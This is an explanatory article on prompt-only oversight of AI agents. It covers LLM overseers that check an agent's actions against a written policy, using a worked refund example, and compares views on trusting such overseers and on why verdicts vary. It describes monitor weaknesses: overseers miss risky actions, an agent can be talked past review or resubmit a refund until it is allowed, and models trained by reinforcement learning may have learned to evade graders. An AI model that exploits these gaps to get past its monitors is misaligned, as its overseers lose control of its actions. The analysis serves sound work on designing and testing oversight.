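# Can an Oversight Protocol Written Only as Prompts Be Reproduced and Trusted?

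## What a prompt-only oversight protocol is

A prompt-only oversight protocol is a way to monitor or restrain an AI system using rules that exist only as text that a model reads. Usually one language model does some work, such as answering customers or editing files, and a second model, the overseer, checks that work against written instructions, called the policy text. Published studies often call the overseer a judge. The overseer gives a verdict, such as allowing the action, blocking it, or escalating it to a person. An operator can also put the rules into the working model's own instructions and rely on it to restrain itself.

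Setting up such a protocol takes no retraining and no program that encodes the rules. A company can write the policy in an afternoon and change it by editing a sentence, which explains much of the appeal. But the rules have an effect only through a model's interpretation of them, and that interpretation may change when somebody reruns the check, rewords the policy, moves to another company's servers or replaces the model. An outsider who wants to check the protocol also needs a way to tell whether what they ran matches what the operator ran.

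### System prompts and their precedence

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that software converts a chat into a single sequence of this kind, with special markers that show where each message starts and who sent it. A user message comes from the person typing and an assistant message from the model. A system message, or system prompt, holds the operator's standing instructions and usually comes first.

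By convention, the system prompt applies to the whole conversation and overrides anything later that conflicts with it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who built the RealGuardrails benchmark from system prompts in real applications, stress that this precedence is "not directly programmed but learned". Developers train the model on conversations in which the system prompt takes precedence, or reward it for responses that respect the system prompt. People often compare this to privilege in computing, but an operating system refuses what an ordinary user may not do, while no line of code discards a message that conflicts with the system prompt. The model has only a learned tendency, which can fail by accident or under attack. In some models, the formatting does little to reinforce it. The published template for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, put the system message in front of the conversation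 with no marker to identify it.

The behaviour that developers train toward can be stated exactly. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, ranks messages in the order system, developer, user, tool (a tool message carries the output of an outside program). The procedure starts with all possible responses and keeps those that satisfy the system message. It then takes each lower-ranked message in turn. If any of the remaining responses satisfy that message, it keeps only those; otherwise it ignores the message. A computer could follow this procedure exactly if each instruction were given as a set of permitted responses, but instructions are written in prose, so the model has to approximate it.

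Guo and colleagues trained the approximation using a second model as an attacker. The attacker wrote a lower-ranked message that conflicted with a higher-ranked one, tried it on the model in training, and revised it to be more effective. A short Python program then checked whether the response followed the higher-ranked instruction, and this result determined the model's reward. GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On the handwritten part of RealGuardrails, which contains no hacking tricks, its score rose from 0.82 to 0.89, which still leaves about one failure in nine on cases that a person would find straightforward.

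Models can also fail to follow instructions that don't conflict. Mu and colleagues added up to 20 simple if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, then sent messages that should trigger them. Nothing in the test conflicted, but every model's pass rate fell toward zero as the number of rules grew. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. However, the real system prompts in the same study contained 5.1 such rules on average, which shows that operators do ask models to follow several at once.

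### Rules in training and rules in software

A simple test separates a prompt-only rule from its neighbours: delete the text and see whether the rule survives. A prompt-only rule disappears.

A rule that a developer has trained into a model remains when the prompt is removed, because training has changed the model's weights. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a public document of intended behaviour that the company trains its models toward. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the document, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because a model may learn the wrong lesson from those it does cover. Traditional safety classifiers are further removed from written rules. Such a classifier learns from thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe and, in the words of OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), "never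 actually sees the safety policy". Changing the policy therefore requires retraining the classifier.

The model introduced in that announcement, gpt-oss-safeguard, is a borderline case. OpenAI trained it to read and apply policies, but the operator supplies the policy with each request. It passes the deletion test as a prompt-only overseer because training gave it the skill of reading rules but not the rules themselves. OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, though less flexible, can still classify more accurately.

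Outside enforcement also survives deletion. It means any limit that ordinary software, permissions or people impose and that holds whatever the model outputs. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, has both prose rules and outside enforcement. In its "auto mode", an overseer follows rules written in prose to review risky commands before they run. An organisation can add a rule against a destructive action, but an individual developer can add an exception that overrides it, and Anthropic's documentation warns that the combination is "not a hard policy boundary". Even the rules that the documentation describes as unconditional are sentences that the overseer has to interpret. For actions that must never run, the documentation points to a separate setting that blocks matching commands before the overseer sees them.

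Software rules can also fail, because they match patterns. In the same documentation, a rule that requires human approval for commands beginning with "git push" (which uploads code) misses a push with an extra option between the two words. An overseer that understands the command would catch both. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's comparable overseer as a system that "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", which is also true of prompt-only oversight in general.

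### A refund overseer, step by step

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent handle complaints. The agent can look up orders and propose refunds, but each proposal goes to an overseer first. The shop has written this policy text:

> You review refunds that our shop's agent proposes. Read the log, apply the rules below, and answer with one word: ALLOW, BLOCK or ESCALATE.
>
> 1. Block a refund if the customer asked for it more than 30 days after delivery.
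> 2. Block a refund on a final-sale item unless the log records that the item arrived damaged.
> 3. Escalate a refund of more than $200 if rules 1 and 2 do not block it.
> 4. Allow every other refund.

Twelve days after delivery, a customer complains that a $60 lamp, bought in a final sale, arrived with a cracked base. The agent finds the order, records the damage in its log and proposes a refund. The shop's code holds the payment and sends a request to the overseer, with the policy text as the system prompt and the log as the user message. Rule 1 does not apply at twelve days. Rule 2 would block the refund, but the exception applies. The amount is below $200, so the correct verdict under rule 4 is ALLOW. The code finds that word in the overseer's reply and releases the payment.

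The software in this arrangement acts on the overseer's verdict, but this is not outside enforcement, because the code only checks which of three words the overseer returned. It does not check the lamp, the date or the amount. If the overseer answers ALLOW to a refund of $5,000, the shop pays $5,000. If the shop's payment provider refuses any refund above $200 without a manager's login, then rule 3 has outside enforcement, but the other rules still have none.

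Many factors besides the policy text affect the verdict, although the text looks like the whole protocol. These other factors make up the deployment configuration. They include the developer, which is the company that trained the model, and the host, which is the company that runs it and answers requests. The two are easy to confuse, but they may be different companies.

| Part of the configuration | What it means for the shop |
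|---|---|
| Snapshot | Which fixed, dated version of the model gives the verdicts |
| Host | Whose servers run the model |
| Numerical precision | How finely the host rounds the numbers in the model's arithmetic |
| Sampling settings | How much chance enters into the choice of each token |
| Message format | Whether the policy travels as a system or a user message, and which markers surround it |
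| Tools | Whether the overseer can open the order record or sees only the log |
| Answer-reading code | What counts as ALLOW, and what happens if the reply contains none of the three words |

None of this appears in the policy text, and the shop may not have chosen some of it deliberately. Small choices can matter a lot. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models, built on the same base model, that need different markers around a user's message and perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The last row is also easy to overlook. If the overseer replies "I would not ALLOW this" and the code only searches for the word ALLOW, the shop pays a refund that the overseer rejected. Claude Code instead blocks the action when it cannot parse the overseer's response.

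The choice of model also affects what the overseer misses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop with an AI shopkeeper. The company added a "CEO" agent to make the shopkeeper less generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic was not surprised that the two agents shared blind spots, since both ran on the same underlying model.

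### Overseers in use in 2026

Prompted overseers are now ordinary products, and Claude Code's auto mode is the best documented. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the overseer works from a fixed prompt with slots where the operator can write what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make. Apart from that prompt, it sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the overseer into a bad decision. The overseer first makes a quick yes-or-no check, then reviews anything it flagged more slowly, with written reasoning. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

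Anthropic tested this design on 10,000 ordinary commands, and the overseer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the overseer had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) justifies the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown one planted, clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The experiment compares auto mode with tired people clicking through prompts, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

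OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for its coding agent, Codex. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes one research version, a "superego" agent that checks another agent's plans against written constitutions. Researchers also use prompted judges to grade other models. Mu and colleagues used one to score RealGuardrails, and it agreed with their own labels on 94% of 134 responses.

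### Four properties that are easy to confuse

When someone calls an overseer "reliable", they may mean any of four things. The simplest is repeatability, which means that sending the identical request to the identical configuration gives the same verdict each time. Reproducibility is a stronger claim. It means that an auditor who sets up the refund overseer from the shop's records, perhaps on another host, gets the same verdicts as the shop. Stability under rewording means that the verdicts stay the same when the shop rephrases a rule without changing its meaning, for example from "more than 30 days after delivery" to "later than 30 days from the delivery date". Correctness means that the verdict is the one the policy calls for.

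Research on reliability already makes some of these distinctions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) separates consistency across repeated runs of one task from robustness to paraphrases, formatting changes and other mild disturbances. Correctness is the property people most often infer from the others, but the others don't establish it.

If the overseer in the cracked lamp example always overlooks the exception in rule 2, it will answer BLOCK in all of a hundred runs, on another host, and under a reworded policy. It is perfectly stable by every measure, but it denies every customer with a damaged final-sale item a refund that the policy grants.

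The standard formula for consistency has the same gap. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An overseer that gets the lamp right in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, while one that never gets it right scores 1, the maximum.

Some real judges are consistent but biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 models through about 541,000 judgments, many of which asked the model to pick the better of two responses. Two of the models scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own repeated judgments, yet strongly favored the response in one position. The more biased of the two, Qwen 3 8B, chose one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. The paper points out that a judge that always picked the first response would repeat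 itself perfectly.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, directly measured whether judges change their verdicts when the right answer changes. They asked seven models whether scientific claims went further than the evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. At a comparable level of stability, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when it should have stayed the same, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when it should have changed. The refund overseer would fail the same test. Replacing "damaged" with "intact" in the log changes the right verdict from ALLOW to BLOCK, but the overseer answers BLOCK to both.

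Repeating a request takes almost no effort, but checking correctness requires an answer key. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that measuring how often any judge is right requires gold labels, which are correct answers fixed independently of the judge. The shop would need staff to decide a sample of refunds by hand. If one refund in fifty involves a damaged final-sale item, an overseer that ignores the exception can still be right 98% of the time overall, and about one in eight random samples of 100 refunds would contain no such item. The shop would do better to write test cases for the exception.

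## Three views on how far such a protocol can be trusted

Test cases for the damaged-item exception show how the shop's overseer performed on the day of the test. Whether the shop can rely on the overseer next month, after an edit to rule 1 or a change of model, depends on what one takes the policy text to be. Researchers, developers and lawyers give three main answers. On the text view, written rules are the best available means of oversight because people can read and correct them. On the intent view, written rules record what somebody wanted but cannot show what a model does. On the instrument view, an overseer is like a thermometer, and people should trust it only in the setup where they have measured its error. The writers don't use these labels, and several concede a good deal to the other views.

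### The text view

The first argument for text is that it is easier to revise than a classifier trained on labelled examples. When an online platform changes its moderation guidelines, relabelling the old examples is often impractical, as Palla, Redondo García and colleagues point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025). In the approach they describe, the platform puts the guidelines themselves into the prompt and edits them there.

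The full argument has four premises: people can read the rules, they can correct them quickly, they can use the same rules with many models, and models understand rules written in ordinary language.

*MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules about which personal details in a document count as private should be readable. Because these rules are in a prompt rather than in the model's weights, a hospital or a bank can inspect, change and audit them without retraining anything. In the MAC system, several models draft and revise the rules from a small set of labelled documents, but the result is still a list of sentences, so an operator can delete one without changing the rest.

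A faulty prompt can be corrected quickly, as xAI showed with its chatbot Grok. In May 2025 Grok began producing political statements about "white genocide", which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt early on May 14. By May 16, The Decoder reported, the company had restored the earlier version and promised to publish its prompts. Nobody could have found the offending sentence by searching the model's weights. OpenAI also relies on quick changes when it releases new models. It often starts with strict policies for its internal overseer, Safety Reasoner, and adjusts them as it learns which risks arise.

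Watson and colleagues designed their superego agent to run alongside potentially any language model without fine-tuning. They also built a prototype marketplace where users can share constitutions and adapt one another's.

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about understanding. It proposes that an agent consult written rules before every consequential action, then proceed, correct itself or escalate to a person. Organisations can keep the rules in the language they already use, and auditors can inspect the agent's written reasoning. Research into workplace compliance found that people who have internalised a rule follow it more robustly than people who obey only under surveillance. Bandara and colleagues therefore expect agents that reason about their rules to follow them more robustly than agents that have a filter around them.

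They also concede that a language model doesn't internalise rules as people do. It reads them afresh each time, may reach different conclusions on different runs, and can be manipulated. This weakens the analogy considerably, because people's robustness comes from years of socialisation, which a prompt doesn't supply.

The premises about reading and correcting are true of the text whatever the model does. The shop can compare two versions of rule 1 even if the overseer ignores both. The other premises depend on how models behave. Anyone can copy a policy to another model, but the copy is only useful if the new model applies it the same way. Supporters of the text view acknowledge this. Thareja and colleagues say that authors have to test whether their rules work, and Palla and colleagues recommend comparing the model's decisions with human ones.

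The view is therefore most defensible as a comparison between kinds of overseer. Every kind needs testing, but when a prompted one fails, its operator can read the rule, propose a fix and try it the same afternoon. This works best when the fault is in the text, as it was with Grok. Rule 2 is written correctly, so rereading it will not reveal the problem if the overseer overlooks the exception for damaged items.

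### The intent view

Proposals for an American regulator of advanced AI models have raised the question of what should count as evidence that a model is safe. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, answer that system prompts cannot be the main evidence. They accept much of the text view. A documented prompt shows design choices, and its history can show who changed an instruction, when and why. It may even expose a gap between a company's public commitments and its internal practice. Their objection concerns the step from the text to the model's behaviour, and it runs roughly as follows:

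1. A system prompt gives evidence of what its author wants the model to do.
2. What the model does also depends on the task, the phrasing, the length of the context, the model itself and any other safeguards.
3. People interpret an instruction through social and institutional understandings, while a model responds to statistical patterns from its training. A reader therefore cannot infer the model's behaviour from the plain meaning of the words.
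4. So an assessor who approves the text has approved an intention. Evidence of safety has to come from the system's outputs.

The instruction to be "truth-seeking", which recent US rules require, illustrates the third step. It might mean citing sources, stating uncertainty, rejecting false premises or presenting contested evidence. A regulator would have to choose among these meanings, and the model might still act on a different one.

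Neumann and colleagues see two dangers in approving text. The first is the certification of intent, in which a company submits well-written instructions that meet every formal criterion but that the model doesn't follow. An assessor who looks only at the wording never finds out. An inspector might approve the shop's rule 2 because it contains a clear exception for damaged goods, although the overseer blocks every such refund. The second danger is misleading compliance, which involves deliberate concealment. A company can write the prompt that a regulator hopes to see while it shapes the model's behaviour by other means, such as fine-tuning or code hidden in the prompt. The shop could show the inspector its generous policy and run it on a model that it had trained to refuse refunds.

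The Grok incident also appears in this argument, as evidence of instability. Neumann and colleagues observe that changes to a system prompt can have large effects within hours, but the model needed further adjustments afterwards. Both sides can be right about the incident, because it shows that prompts can strongly affect behaviour, which the text view depends on, but not that anyone can predict the effect of a given sentence.

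*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), the research behind the article, reviews claims about system-level instructions in 287 papers. For each purpose it examines, including alignment, stability and auditability, some papers reported that instructions helped and others that they fell short. It also examines a US executive order of July 2025 that lets companies selling language models to federal agencies disclose a system prompt as evidence of ideological neutrality. The guidance that implements the order mentions system prompts in several categories of disclosure, but not under model evaluations. Neumann and colleagues infer that its drafters assumed inspecting a prompt's wording was enough, and they warn of a "compliance illusion".

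The paper is more sceptical than the article about whether prompts reveal intent. Developers, deployers and users can each add instructions, often without seeing one another's, so a single prompt may not show what the whole system is meant to do. But the review collects what researchers claimed between 2022 and 2025. It does not measure how often instructions fail, and many of the models are now old. It is better evidence that the reliability of prompts is unsettled than that prompts are unreliable. Neumann and colleagues reply that better models would not remove the core problem, because a readable prompt would still be no substitute for evidence of behaviour.

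*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion on different grounds, that oversight needs external constraints as well as prompts. An agent that summarises email, for example, should have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. The paper examines the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight and resistance to attack when agents are put to high-risk uses. A prompt telling an agent not to delete files is, they write, "not a security control", because the model may not follow it. Models also learn from text that contains many examples of people and organisations evading oversight. Some then go through reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats behaviour that earns reward, and evading a human or automated grader may have earned reward. Any resulting tendency to evade oversight comes from training, so a prompt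 added at deployment cannot guarantee that it is absent.

This reasoning shows only that evasion is possible, and a rule without a guarantee may still work nearly all the time. The reasoning also applies less directly to the shop. Nannini and colleagues list refunds among the ordinary tasks of customer-service agents, and they treat such an agent as high-risk only when it is part of decisions about credit or insurance. The engineering advice still fits the shop's payments.

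Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that even a well-tested moderation prompt leaves a community without meaningful accountability. Volunteer moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise norms, and a model cannot take responsibility for its decisions. Similarly, even with an accurate refund overseer, it would be unclear who answers to a customer who disputes the verdict.

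### The instrument view

If evidence has to come from outputs, someone must decide how to measure them and how far the results apply. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) treats the overseer as a measuring instrument with two inputs, the policy text and the record of what an agent did. The right answer depends partly on the policy, whereas in an ordinary test of prompts it is fixed in advance. A sound overseer must therefore keep its verdict when only the wording changes and shift it in the expected direction when the rules become stricter or more lenient.

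To measure how an overseer responds to changes in the case under review, Chen and colleagues use the two rates from their test of scientific claims. S is the rate at which verdicts rightly stay the same, and R is the rate at which they rightly change. They prove that neither number limits the other, so R can be high or low when S is high. An overseer that answers BLOCK to everything has S = 1 and R = 0. An overseer that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both average 0.5 despite failing in opposite ways, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting the two numbers together.

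Measurement also separates random error from bias. Suppose an overseer's numerical scores are off by b on average and vary randomly with variance σ². If the runs are independent, the average of n runs has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, so more runs reduce σ²/n but not b². *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, describes judges as "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". The shop could run its overseer five times on each refund and take the majority verdict, which would correct occasional errors. But if the overseer usually fails to apply the exception for damaged items, the majority verdict on those items would be wrong more often than a single run.

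Even advocates of measurement can misread what a score measures. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes checking that a judge is consistent before comparing it with people. One measure it uses is marginal reliability, V/(V + E), where V is the variance in true quality among the samples and E is the variance of the judge's estimation error. The paper interprets a low value as a sign that the model lacks the basic capability to judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* objects that the value also depends on the samples. If E = 1 in both cases, a judge scores 0.8 on varied samples (V = 4) but only 0.5 on similar ones (V = 1). This objection is a reason to use direct measures instead, such as how often the judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects on each line of a checklist.

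On the instrument view, an overseer's error can be measured, but it depends on the policy text, the deployment configuration and the kind of cases in the test. A measurement therefore justifies trust only for the combination tested, within the error found. If any part of that combination changes, the operator has to measure again. For this reason, Weng and colleagues want each published result to include the model snapshot and the date of the audit.

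The comparison with a thermometer fails when people try to influence the reading. A customer who discovers that the overseer accepts any mention of damage as true will start mentioning damage, and the error rate measured on last month's honest complaints will no longer apply. Testers can add hostile cases, but only those they think of.

### What the views share

Suppose the shop changes the limit in rule 1 from 30 days to 45. A supporter of the text view would start using the new sentence, keep the old version available and watch the log. A supporter of the intent view would check verdicts under the new rule before anyone relied on it, and would keep the payment provider's limit in place whatever the verdicts were. On the instrument view, the old error rate applies only to the old policy, so the shop should rerun its test cases and add some with requests on days 31 to 45.

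The three parties differ in what they assume before seeing the evidence, but all would keep dated copies of the policy and eventually look at verdicts. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh accept that system prompts affect behaviour. OpenAI presents its policy-reading models as one layer among several.

### Five questions that divide them

Five factual questions bear on which assumption is safest. No results could refute the claim that instructions provide no guarantee, because a rule that has held a thousand times may fail the next time. But results can show how much the lack of a guarantee matters in practice.

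1. **Does the identical request get the identical verdict?** Near-perfect repeatability would help the text view, since an operator could then trace a changed verdict to a changed rule. Modest noise at a steady rate would suit the instrument view, because testers can measure it and allow for it. Noise that rose and fell without warning would favour the intent view and would also undermine the instrument view, as a calibration could expire without anyone noticing.

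2. **Does the verdict survive an equivalent rewrite of the policy?** *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in wording can alter moderation decisions on the same content. If the excess flip rate were close to zero across many models, people could treat the rules they read as the rules in force, as the text view assumes. A rate that differed between overseers but stayed stable for each would favour the instrument view. Large, erratic effects would support the intent view.

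3. **Does the policy work the same way on another model?** *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) names a change in the underlying model as one of three sources of drift, along with changes in the inputs and in the surrounding system. The text view predicts that a clear policy will carry over with little loss. If error rates changed but a new round of tests captured the change, the instrument view would gain. The intent view would gain most if the same words led to different conduct that ordinary tests missed.

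4. **Can outsiders repeat the result?** If an auditor could get the operator's verdicts from the policy text and the name of the model, the text view's promise of public checking would hold. If the auditor also needed the full deployment configuration, that would favour the instrument view. If repetition failed even then, or the model was no longer available, the published text would be evidence of little more than intent, and nobody could check the old measurements either.

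5. **Do written rules hold under pressure?** Pressure includes deliberate attacks, persuasive users and goals that conflict with the rules. The text view would gain if rules held in cases that their authors had not anticipated. The instrument view needs failures under pressure to occur at about the rate that earlier tests predicted. If attackers kept finding failures that those tests had missed, the intent view would have the better case, and operators would need outside enforcement wherever a single failure is too costly.

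## Same prompt, same model name, different verdicts

If the shop sends the log of the cracked lamp to its overseer on Monday, then sends the same log and policy text to a model of the same name on Tuesday, the verdict can change. Random sampling and rounding make verdicts vary from one request to the next. New serving software, compression of the model or an unannounced change at the host can shift verdicts for as long as the change lasts. Repeating the request after such a change will not reveal the shift, because every run may give the same new answer.

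### Chance in the choice of words

A language model computes a score for every token that could come next, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities. A token i with score zᵢ has probability exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

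Suppose the overseer answers with a single token, and ALLOW scores 2 points higher than BLOCK, with ESCALATE far behind. At T = 1, the shop gets ALLOW 88% of the time and BLOCK 12%. At T = 0.5, BLOCK falls to about 2%. At T = 0, the software takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the overseer should answer ALLOW every time.

The gap between the top two scores, or margin, matters as much as the temperature. With a margin of 8 instead of 2, BLOCK would come up about once in 3,000 requests even at T = 1. Sampling therefore changes verdicts mostly in borderline cases. If the overseer writes out its reasoning before the verdict, each word of that reasoning is also sampled, and an early difference can lead to a different argument.

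### Rounding, and other people's requests

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but hosted models still give varying answers under it. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

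A model computes its scores from an enormous number of such sums. The discrepancies are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". Greedy decoding picks "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another because rounding has swapped the top two scores. The model then continues from a different word in each run.

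Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a common explanation for these differences is incomplete. The explanation is that the graphics processors (GPUs) running the models perform many additions at once and might finish them in any order. But when the lab repeatedly multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU, the result was identical to the last bit every time.

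A host processes requests from many customers together in batches, and the batch size varies with traffic. The size affects how the software divides up the sums, and so the order of the additions. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, the lab calls this varying load the main reason why nearly all hosted models fail to give the same output reliably for the same prompt. The shop's verdict on a lamp can thus depend on how many other customers were using the host at that moment.

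The effect can be large when a model writes at length. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Reasoning models diverged on almost every problem within about the first 100 tokens. Different chains of reasoning can still end in the same verdict, so these figures don't directly measure how often a refund verdict would change. They suggest that rounding has more chances to change the verdict when an overseer reasons for several pages than when it answers in a word.

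Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit numbers, which made greedy decoding much more repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted these routines. The routines slowed SGLang by 34% on average, compared with a 61.5% slowdown in the lab's own report. SGLang also lets the caller fix the random seed for each request, so sampled answers can be repeatable too.

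These routines guarantee repetition only on one GPU architecture, so an auditor with a different generation of hardware could still get a different verdict. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* tries to fix this by restricting the arithmetic to a standard operation that every chip rounds in the same way. An operator that runs its own model can switch such features on, but one that rents a model depends on what the host offers. A deterministic server also hides a near tie without resolving it. The overseer gives the same verdict every time, so the operator no longer sees the changing verdicts that would have marked the case as doubtful.

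### How often judges contradict themselves

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured repeat noise with more repetitions than most earlier work. It used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, ethics and factual knowledge. Each task had two good answers, and each judge said which was better 50 times at a temperature of 1.

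Yagubyan defines the flip rate of a task as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. If a judge prefers one answer 43 times and the other 7 times, the flip rate is 14%. The average was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall. Leaving ties aside, two runs of a task with flip rate f disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), which is 24% when f is 14%. Across all the tasks, the share of disagreeing pairs is between 13.6% and 23.5%, depending on how the flips are distributed. Yagubyan's interpretation, that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun, is near the bottom of that range.

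Flip rates varied widely across tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and on roughly a third of the tasks the judges never flipped. Fifteen tasks, mostly in coding, writing and reasoning, averaged 23.6%, while the other fourteen averaged 2.9%. The judges also differed in which tasks they flipped on. On the two ethics tasks, GPT-4o-mini never flipped, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27%.

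At a temperature of zero, with ten runs per task, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, though GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one task. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to rounding and batching at the host. But the study also shuffled which answer came first from run to run, so the prompts were not strictly identical, and a judge that favors the first answer could change its verdict for that reason alone. The published rates may therefore overstate how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated exactly.

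They are also a poor guide to how the refund overseer would behave. Both models are old and come from the same developer. The paired answers were deliberately close in quality, each averaging more than nine points out of ten, so often neither was clearly better. The lamp case, by contrast, has a definite answer under the shop's policy. A better parallel would be a log that mentions "a small scuff on the base", since rule 2 doesn't settle whether a scuff is damage.

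A numerical score would have the same problem. When the same judges rated single answers from 1 to 10, noise between repeated ratings made up 44.7% of the variance in scores, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. If the shop asked its overseer for a risk score and blocked everything above 7, refunds scored near 7 would be blocked on some runs and allowed on others.

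### When a majority vote helps

A majority vote can reduce variation between repeated runs, but it cannot correct a bias. How much it helps depends on how that variation is distributed across cases. Suppose that 6.8% of repeat pairs disagree, a figure borrowed from research on policy rewording.

We first assume that the noise is the same for every refund. Let e be the chance that a single verdict differs from the overseer's usual verdict on that refund. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them differs from the usual verdict, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 0.068 gives e ≈ 3.5%. A majority of three runs differs from the usual verdict only if at least two of the runs do, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 0.4%. The two extra requests therefore remove about nine-tenths of the noise.

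Now assume that the overseer always gives the same verdict on most refunds but is equally likely to answer ALLOW or BLOCK on a few. Two runs on one of those few disagree half the time, so such cases must make up 13.6% of the total to produce the same 6.8%. (The match with Yagubyan's average flip rate is a coincidence.) A majority vote over three runs, or three hundred, is still equally likely to come out ALLOW or BLOCK in these cases, so voting doesn't reduce the disagreement.

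The table shows the share of repeat pairs that disagree before and after voting. It includes an intermediate pattern, in which the overseer splits 70 to 30 on 16.2% of refunds and gives the same verdict every time on the rest.

| Where the noise sits | One verdict | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all refunds | 6.8% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| In refunds that split 70 to 30 | 6.8% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
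| In refunds that are coin flips | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

Yagubyan's results look more like the lower rows. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A majority vote of three runs raised this to only 90%, and reaching 95% took eleven runs. If the noise had been spread evenly across tasks, three runs would have reached about 95%. On the fifteen unsteady tasks, reaching 90% took fifteen runs, and fifty runs did not reach 95%.

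An average noise rate is therefore not enough for planning. The shop should send each test case about ten times and check the results case by case. If the verdicts vary only on the scuffed lamps, the shop can define damage more precisely in rule 2 or have the overseer escalate whenever its runs disagree. The arithmetic also holds only if the runs are independent. At a temperature of zero on a quiet server, three requests may all get the same rounding, and the vote would then count one answer three times.

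Because verdicts vary, an agent can also get a refund allowed by proposing it repeatedly. If the overseer allows a refund half the time, three proposals have a 7 in 8 chance of at least one ALLOW. Even if it wrongly allows a refund only 3.5% of the time, ten proposals have about a 30% chance. The shop can prevent this by storing the first verdict on each refund and reusing it until the facts in the log change.

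### Five programs, one set of models

A serving program sits between the model's weights and the shop's request. It formats the messages, runs the arithmetic and chooses the tokens. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei et al., 2026) compared five of these programs on one GPU, using three models and six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. The models were very small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, because the full set of combinations required about 7.2 million answers from each model.

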